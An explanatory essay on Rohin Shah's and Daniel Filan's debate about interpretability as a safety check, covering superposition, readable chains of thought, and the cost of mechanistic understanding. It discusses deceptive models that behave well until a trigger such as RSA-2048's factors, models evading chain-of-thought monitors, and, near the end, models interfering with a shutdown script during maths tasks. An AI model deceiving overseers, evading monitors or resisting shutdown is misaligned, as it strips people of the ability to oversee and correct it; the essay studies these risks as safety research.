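Deception is harder, because a deceptive system would try to keep people from noticing. Matthew Barnett argued in 2019 that a deceptive model could adapt to fool transparency tools, so that only a checker about as smart as the model could catch it. In a late-2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah agreed with Hubinger's reply that the tools only have to stop a model from becoming deceptive, not expose every possible deceptive model. If a model gradually learns to deceive during training, its early attempts will be clumsy and much easier to catch. This argument again relies on gradual change, but within a single model during training, which a gradual takeoff across the industry would not guarantee.

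Shah still held much the same view in December 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He thought people could study many of the underlying problems in advance, including the need for interpretability. But he acknowledged that at some point AI systems will become powerful enough to take over, and that a misaligned system might behave well until then. Methods developed on weaker systems would have to keep working past that point.

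### The forecast that AI would use human concepts

Shah also expected interpretability to become easier as AI improved. In his summary of the AI Impacts interview in issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that AI systems would start to use the same features and concepts as people. Much more intelligent systems would eventually find better concepts that are alien to us. But a system "10x more intelligent than us" would probably still use concepts that people could understand, so people could ask it to help with later systems. Shah told the interviewers that ten times was a terrible way to quantify the idea.

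Shah reasoned that a system that makes predictions in one narrow area can rely on features that work only there. As its training covers more of the world, he thought, those features stop helping, and the ones that remain are useful almost everywhere. People also learned from a broad range of experience, so he expected the system's features to be broadly similar to human concepts. His examples included agency, deception, causality and three-dimensional space. He called some of this raw intuition.

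Olah had made a similar forecast for a different reason, but Shah did not know of it when he gave the interview. Olah thought that weak models are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and use confused ones instead. He had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier. He expected models to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached about human-level performance, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Shah guessed that the turning point would come later, at ten times human intelligence, but gave no separate evidence for the higher figure.

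One of the interviewers, Sara Haxhia, did not see why this would make a network easier to read. Shah agreed that nobody would learn much by looking directly at activations, just as nobody could understand him from the electrical signals in his brain. He meant that tools such as Olah's feature visualization would give clearer results. In what he called a straw version of the idea, a researcher might find a neuron that detects whether one speaker in a conversation is trying to deceive the other.

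Daniel Filan, another doctoral student at Berkeley, raised a similar objection when he later reviewed Hubinger's post. Even if a network uses concepts that are easy to understand, he argued, people may not be able to recover them from the level they can inspect. Neuroscientists, for example, still cannot identify most human concepts from the brain's wiring. Filan was not convinced by the evidence from image classifiers either. Their concepts look close to ours, but he thought it was hard to reason about them with confidence without knowing how a network constructs them. He also noted that players had learned a lot from the moves of strong Go programs, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from looking inside one.

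Shah's optimism did not depend much on the forecast. He told AI Impacts there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those focused on the long-term future. In their summary, the interviewers ranked growing interpretability second among his reasons. In issue 80, however, he wrote that he had not emphasized enough that most of his optimism came from expecting warning signs that researchers would not ignore, and from thinking that the arguments for AI risk were not watertight. He said specific arguments like the one about concepts added little, except as examples of how things might go well. He also called the forecast quite weak if takeoff was discontinuous.

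#### Polysemantic neurons in larger networks

A reader commenting on issue 116 made the forecast more testable by predicting that much larger networks, such as GPT-3, would build more features out of simpler ones, rely less on polysemantic neurons, and be harder to fool by pasting objects into pictures. The person who replied, probably Shah because it was his newsletter, agreed with all three predictions and the reasoning behind them.

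The prediction about polysemantic neurons has fared badly, since such neurons are a main reason why researchers have moved away from studying single neurons. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives figures for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. GPT-4 wrote short explanations of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, and only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation. The figures show how far language models were from having one readable concept per neuron, although GPT-2 is too small to test what happens at larger sizes, and GPT-4 may have explained some neurons poorly.

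Superposition suggests why size alone might not help. A layer with *d* neurons has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles, so it can give each feature its own neuron only if it has no more than *d* features. If the directions may overlap slightly, so that the cosine of the angle between any two is at most ε, many more will fit. For a fixed ε and a large enough *d*, the number *N* can grow exponentially:

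N ≈ exp(cε²d)

where *c* is a constant. A larger network has more neurons, but it also learns more about the world and has more features to represent. Its neurons become less polysemantic only if the number of neurons grows faster than the number of useful features, and nothing in Shah's argument about training data implies that it will.

The comment also treated more composition and less polysemanticity as parts of one trend. Anthropic's researchers distinguished composition from superposition in a 2023 note on their Transformer Circuits Thread. A network that represents a red square by combining "red" with "square" is using composition, whether each of those features has its own neuron or shares several with others. So finding composition in a network is not evidence that its neurons have become easier to read.

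The broader claim, that networks would use concepts people recognise, has held up better. Sparse autoencoders often find directions that roughly match human concepts. This is close to Filan's description, in which the concepts are familiar but people need extra machinery to find them. But finding them has been less useful than researchers hoped. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Seb Farquhar report that their team at Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders on various practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. The team had more success with probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a chosen property in a network's activations, and helped deploy them against misuse of Google's Gemini models. A probe can detect something people already know to look for without explaining how the network computes it.

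#### Readable chains of thought

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can mostly follow it. Shah did not predict this, but it is the best support for his forecast. Shah and Farquhar attribute the readability to the models' early training on human text, which makes them tend to reason in ordinary language.

A written chain of thought does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar argue that the mismatches tend to occur on easy tasks, which the model could do without writing anything down. On a hard task, the model needs the text as working memory, so the text has to contain relevant information. Their team found in tests that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need the chain of thought to do the task. The team also devised a measure called opaque serial depth to estimate how far the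 argument holds for new kinds of model.

This partly vindicates Shah. Systems far more capable than those of 2019 are easier to follow in at least one important respect, and they reason in human concepts. But people can follow them because they write out their reasoning in a human language, while most of their neurons remain hard to interpret. This advantage could disappear if developers build models that reason in activations instead of words. Shah and Farquhar say a key goal of their interpretability work is to prepare for that.

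The upper range of Shah's forecast remains untested. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that one of his original worries was that models might become so smart that people would find their reasoning alien and hard to follow. He said this was "basically not true of current AI systems", so he did not take success in aligning them as much evidence about later ones. Likewise, their readable reasoning is little evidence of whether his forecast would hold for a system ten times as intelligent as a person.

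### Four motivations for transparency

Shah gave his most systematic statement of why transparency matters in comments on a forum post about transparency and AGI safety, written after the Circuits articles had begun to appear. The post offered four motivations:

1. Understanding current networks would improve forecasts of when AGI will arrive.
2. Transparency seems necessary for inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a system keeps pursuing the goal it was trained for in new situations.
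3. A good solution to transparency would be sufficient for safety, because people could notice that a system was misaligned and choose not to deploy it.
4. Transparency would be useful even if AI went well by default.

In the opinion he drafted for the newsletter, Shah accepted the second and third, the two that bear directly on safety. The post's case for the second was that the alternatives looked inadequate. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it on them, but they cannot guarantee that they will find every failure. Formal verification requires someone to specify the possible inputs, which is hard for a system that can receive almost anything. The post's author admitted that this did not prove transparency is necessary. Shah gave another reason to look inside a model. Developers usually train language models to produce outputs that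 people like, which rewards convincing outputs whether or not they are true.

For the fourth motivation, the post had mentioned better priorities for charitable work and more capable, robust systems. Shah accepted it instead because governments would have to decide how to regulate AI systems even if every system tried to help its users. Transparent systems would make that easier, and might make it possible to give people a right to an explanation of decisions that affect them.

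Shah was less persuaded that interpretability would improve forecasts of AGI. To improve them, he would start with the inputs to the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, which estimates how much computing power advanced AI will need. The post's author thought interpretability might show whether current methods could reach AGI. Shah already expected them to, because performance had been rising predictably and he knew of no compelling reason for it to stop, so he saw less value in investigating the question.

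Another commenter challenged the third motivation. The post had imagined people looking inside an AI meant to run a paperclip factory, finding knowledge of biological weapons, and deciding not to use the AI. The commenter replied that a competent system might work out a catastrophic plan only after deployment. The author answered that a system with fixed weights can plan only with the knowledge it already has. The commenter thought it could still combine knowledge that looked harmless separately to make a weapon, so an inspector would need to understand both the system's knowledge and what the system could do with it.

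## Why Shah doubted that full understanding could serve as a safety check

To meet that objection, an inspector would have to understand nearly everything the system computes. In a 2020 forum post, Daniel Filan argued for aiming at roughly that level of understanding. He wrote that most alignment researchers have a blueprint for building a safe system, but that he had none. He wanted to understand whatever systems people built, and hoped this understanding would work as a filter that kept the dangerous ones out of use.

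### Filan's pre-deployment check

Filan wanted mechanistic transparency, which means understanding a network's internal workings well enough to restate them as an algorithm that people can follow. Most interpretability research tries to explain why a network gave a particular answer to a particular input, but a mechanistic account also has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. A sorting program such as quicksort is transparent in this sense, but a person who shows their working in an exam is not, because the working explains one answer and reveals little about how they would tackle other questions.

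Developers would use this understanding to decide, before deployment, whether a system had the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try. Filan called this a "zero-shot" determination because they would have to make it without first seeing the system do harm. He assumed that if the check was simple, developers would run it and not deploy a system that failed.

He did not think ordinary testing could replace the check. Developers train and test systems in simulated situations, and nobody can simulate everything that, say, the chief executive of Amazon might face. People will also change their behaviour in response to a new system, sometimes to exploit it. Another of his examples was RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had managed to factor. A deceptive system could behave well until it saw the factors, and no test could include them because the testers would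 not know them.

Filan ruled out using a machine-learning system to do the check's analysis unless people had already made that system transparent and verified it. Developers would also need to know what danger looks like inside a network, so he wanted definitions of terms such as "agent" and "belief" that someone could apply to a network before running it. He acknowledged that people had long failed to find satisfactory definitions of this kind for "belief" and "optimisation". Shah thought a theory of agents would have to cover the ones training produces, rather than ideal ones. Filan replied that a theory of very good agents would be enough, since developers could discard the rest.

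Ideally, developers would train networks to be transparent by adding a penalty for opacity to the quantity that training minimises. Filan cited a few papers to suggest that this might reduce performance only slightly. In one, many different models did about equally well on the same data, so some might be easy to interpret. Shah compared this to arguing that there are many players in the NBA, so there must be short ones. Another paper described networks trained so that a small decision tree could approximate them. On the paper's most realistic task, recognising certain speech sounds, Shah read the results as about 0.95 for the network and 0.75 for the tree, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Filan agreed that none of the papers was very convincing alone. He thought the Circuits articles were the best evidence so far, though not totally compelling.

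### Shah's objection

Shah agreed that analysing neural networks was useful and wanted more people to do it. He disagreed with Filan about how it would prevent a catastrophe. His argument has four premises:

1. Understanding a network mechanistically costs far more than training it.
2. The cost of understanding grows at least in proportion to the network's complexity, and probably faster.
3. Superhuman concepts, and the gaps in any simplified account of a network, add further difficulty.
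4. Developers are unlikely to pay for a check that costs many times as much as the system.

The newsletter covered Filan's post in issue 92, with a summary by a co-writer, Asya, and an opinion by Shah. Shah had posted a draft of the opinion in the forum comments. In the draft, he called mechanistic transparency too strong a goal "given empirical facts about the world", but allowed that it might be better if humanity did not deploy powerful AI without it. In the printed version, he left out this concession and wrote more about how cost would make it hard to get developers to do the work. He also noted there that Filan considered the feasibility of mechanistic transparency an open question.

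Shah was concerned with what developers would do if researchers pushed for transparency, not what he might require if he were in charge, so arguments about the latter were unlikely to sway him. Filan partly agreed, saying he would not be very excited about a method whose cost was necessarily prohibitive. So they mainly disagreed about whether the cost could come down.

#### The estimate of 50,000 to one

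Shah first suggested that a mechanistically understood system might cost 100 times as much as an ordinary one, even if Filan's research went perfectly. Filan thought this was too high if it came from OpenAI's work on image classifiers. Shah replied that he had made the number up, and that an estimate based on that work would be much higher. Training a classifier on ImageNet cost about $50. People had probably spent around 10 person-years trying to understand one classifier, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million:

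$2,500,000 / $50 = 50,000

Shah thought the ratio would fall by a factor of at most 2 if the cost of training included researchers' time, and by another factor of at most 2 if it included trying out different training settings. Including data collection might lower the ratio by a factor of 10, though he was unsure how to count this. Applied in full, the three adjustments divide the ratio by 40, to 1,250.

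The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. The 10 person-years included inventing tools that later researchers could reuse, and the $50 reflected other people's years of work on making training cheap. On the other hand, the 10 person-years had not produced a complete understanding, since the Circuits researchers had sorted only about a tenth of the classifier's neurons into groups.

It also measures the cost of understanding in human salaries. Automation could change that, but Filan's rule against relying on unverified machine-learning systems would have excluded a tool such as GPT-4 from the check. He allowed for a gradual version, in which people verify one system and then use it to help analyse another.

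#### How the cost grows with size

The ratio for a small classifier matters less than what happens to it as networks grow. Filan made a rough estimate from research on language models. In that research, a model's error falls as *C* to the power −0.05 when only the training cost *C* limits it, and as *N* to the power −0.08 when only the number of parameters *N* does. Setting the two equal gives

C ∝ N^(0.08/0.05) = N^1.6

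Filan said it was not at all obvious that one could equate them, but Shah called the result a pretty reasonable estimate. If understanding costs *N* to the power *p*, then for a network *k* times larger the ratio becomes

50,000 × k^(p − 1.6)

The illustrative figures below extend the thread's estimates to a network 1,000 times larger than the classifier. They are not forecasts by Shah or Filan.

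| | Original classifier | 1,000 times larger, understanding grows linearly | 1,000 times larger, understanding grows quadratically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $50 | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Understanding | $2.5 million | $2.5 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| Ratio | 50,000 | about 800 | about 800,000 |

Shah's second premise is therefore weaker than it looks. The effort needed to understand a network can grow faster than the network itself and still shrink relative to the effort needed to train it, as long as *p* is below 1.6. Shah accepted that training effort could plausibly grow faster than network size, which would allow the ratio to fall, but he doubted that the ratio would fall. The result is also sensitive to the estimated training exponent. If it were 2 instead of 1.6, linear growth in the effort of understanding would reduce the ratio to 50.

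But a falling ratio does not make the check affordable. With linear growth and the exponent of 1.6, the ratio falls to 100 when the network is about 31,000 times larger than the classifier. That network would cost around $800 million to train and $80 billion to understand. Filan himself thought that 100 times the training cost was probably somewhat too expensive.

Whether the growth is linear depends on how the parts of a network interact. If the network divides into modules that people can study separately, ten times as many modules mean about ten times as much work. If people also have to study how each pair of modules interacts, ten times as many modules mean about a hundred times as many pairs. Another commenter quoted Wei Dai's guess that a human-level system trained only for capability would have so many interacting modules that no team could understand it. Shah did not expect modules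 that made sense to people to be easy to find, even where they existed.

#### Superhuman concepts and leaky abstractions

People who study an image classifier already have words for most of what it detects. Shah expected interpreting systems to become much harder once they outperform people, and mentioned move 37, a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. His forecast about human concepts depended on broad training, which AlphaGo did not have, so the two views need not conflict. He told Filan that AI would become superhuman much sooner in areas that are not natural to people, such as DNA and protein folding.

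His point about abstractions, unlike the argument about cost, would apply even to a developer with unlimited money. To understand a large network, people have to describe groups of neurons in simpler terms, then describe groups of those groups. These abstractions can be leaky, meaning that the details they leave out affect the result. Shah compared this to programming. Someone who writes a program without using anyone else's code presumably understands it mechanistically, but such programs still often contain bugs. A developer could likewise pay for a full analysis of a network and still miss the danger.

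### Filan's replies

Filan thought mechanistic transparency was quite difficult but not impossible. Few people had tried it, so he thought the lack of success so far was weak evidence against it, and that some people should put a lot of effort into finding out whether it could work. He expected later work to take less effort because the Circuits researchers had learned what to look for. He was also studying how to make networks modular and how to identify their modules, and thought the research was "doing OK".

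He disagreed that systems other than image classifiers would probably be harder to understand. He argued that planning is much more likely than image recognition to involve crisp algorithms that people can state mathematically. This is plausible, since people have written many planning algorithms, while nobody can write down a neat definition of a dog. But a trained network might not plan the way textbook algorithms do. Filan believed that intelligence has a fairly simple mathematical core, though not that every intelligent system contains it. He said his academic training might have biased him towards this view.

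Filan suggested dealing with leaky abstractions by retraining each module to fit the researchers' description of it. He hoped that retraining the modules separately would leave only unrelated errors, which would make the system perform worse rather than fail catastrophically. Shah pointed out that if the description ran fast enough, developers could use it in place of the module. He guessed that neither approach would work well, because good abstractions that do not leak may not exist. Filan accepted that superhuman concepts would make the work harder, but noted that people could learn a new concept from one system and then use it on others.

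A long exchange about laptops revealed a deeper disagreement between Shah and Filan. Shah had said that even with his training in computer science, he did not understand mechanistically how a laptop works, although engineers design laptops to be understandable. Filan replied that no single person has to understand every component, because different people can understand different parts and others can understand how the parts combine. Shah accepted this and dropped the example.

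Another commenter thought the laptop example supported Filan, because engineers had built up their understanding over years of development. Shah then realised that he and the commenter had different processes in mind. The commenter meant that developers would build small modules, understand them, and use them to make larger ones. Shah agreed that this could produce mechanistic transparency, but thought that training one module at a time would leave developers far behind competitors who trained whole systems at once. He had taken Filan to mean that developers would train a whole system and then try to understand it, which was more like studying a laptop that "fell out of the sky". He suggested a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable system all at once, work out what its modules do, and use those modules to train a more capable system.

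Shah again preferred Hubinger's approach of keeping models from becoming deceptive. Hubinger had argued that anyone who has to judge an arbitrary finished model has "already lost". Filan doubted that developers could avoid the problem by making systems gradually more capable and fixing faults as they appeared. At some point they would use a system of a given power for the first time, and its faults might be unlike any they had seen. Shah agreed that some judgement had to come before deployment, since developers can't wait to see whether a system causes extinction, but he thought Filan was asking for too much.

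### Uses that do not require a full check

Shah listed six other ways to prevent a catastrophe, including laws against building powerful AI, standard safety tests, and training methods that produce aligned systems. He found each of them more plausible than a check based on mechanistic understanding. But he thought research on transparency would help with four of the six, and when Filan asked how it could if it was so difficult, he gave an example for each:

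- **Demonstrations.** Researchers could train a system that they expected to be deceptive but that was too weak to take over, and use transparency to show that it was. This would persuade other researchers more than bad behaviour alone, which might be an odd bug.
- **Safety tests.** They could train a small model in a chosen environment and check whether it had learned a prohibited kind of reasoning. At that size the cost might be manageable.
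- **Regulation.** A law could forbid systems above a certain amount of computing power unless they were mechanistically transparent. Cheaper methods would make such a law easier to accept.
- **Alignment methods.** Adversarial training can use a second network to find the first one's failures. If the two share weights, the second may already represent what the first is "thinking", and people might need to understand only its final layer.

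Filan accepted these uses except for regulation. He argued that if transparency barely worked or was extremely expensive, other laws against powerful AI would look better, and making transparency slightly cheaper would not change that. His objection is sound unless research lowers the cost enough to make a law requiring transparency attractive. Shah's other uses do not depend on such a reduction, because a researcher can choose a small model or study only part of a large one.

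Later in 2020, Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Shah wrote in issue 102 that most of them combined a way of specifying what people want with a technique for making the system robust. These techniques included using transparency tools to look inside the model and having a competent supervisor inspect it repeatedly during training. Hubinger told a reader that all eleven needed at least some interpretability to ensure that a system pursued its intended goal.

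In his draft opinion, Shah was glad to see complete proposals set out in one place, and he objected only to Hubinger's habit of judging a goal by what a perfect optimiser would do with it. He did not repeat his argument about cost. The proposals varied in how much understanding they required. Microscope AI needs people to extract what a model has learned, so superhuman concepts would directly obstruct it. Repeated inspection could require less understanding, because an earlier version of the model helps the supervisor examine the next. But a reader pointed out that if a model suddenly realised that it should hide its goals, the helper might realise the same thing while examining it. Hubinger agreed that this could be quite difficult to prevent.

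### DeepMind's more modest aims in 2025

By 2025 some people working on mechanistic interpretability had reached a similar conclusion. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, where Shah also works, had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. According to Wiblin's introduction to their July interview, Nanda now thought this ambition was probably dead, because researchers could not overcome the obstacles before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level systems. Both men expected competition to prevent a complete analysis, though Shah had emphasised money and Nanda emphasised time.

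Nanda still saw value in the field, but he now saw a high chance of a moderate benefit rather than a low chance of an enormous one. He thought a tool that detects deception with medium reliability would still be very useful if developers combined it with other safeguards. DeepMind's shift from sparse autoencoders to simpler tools fits this view.

He also gave an example of an explanation that can pass several tests and still be wrong. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced one fact with another. But if someone mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. The edit had apparently added a strong new signal without removing the old fact. Nanda warned that developers who try to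 delete dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, could make the same mistake and only suppress it. Shah worried about this sort of leak, where a simpler account works until someone tries an unexpected input.

Another of Nanda's cases resembles the demonstrations that Shah had hoped for, except that it required no mechanistic analysis. While solving maths problems, some models had interfered with a script that was going to shut them down. Nanda's team read the models' written reasoning, which suggested that they were confused about their instructions and were trying to finish the task. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, they stopped resisting. Reading a model's reasoning would help less with a system that concealed its reasons, the kind Filan most wanted to catch.
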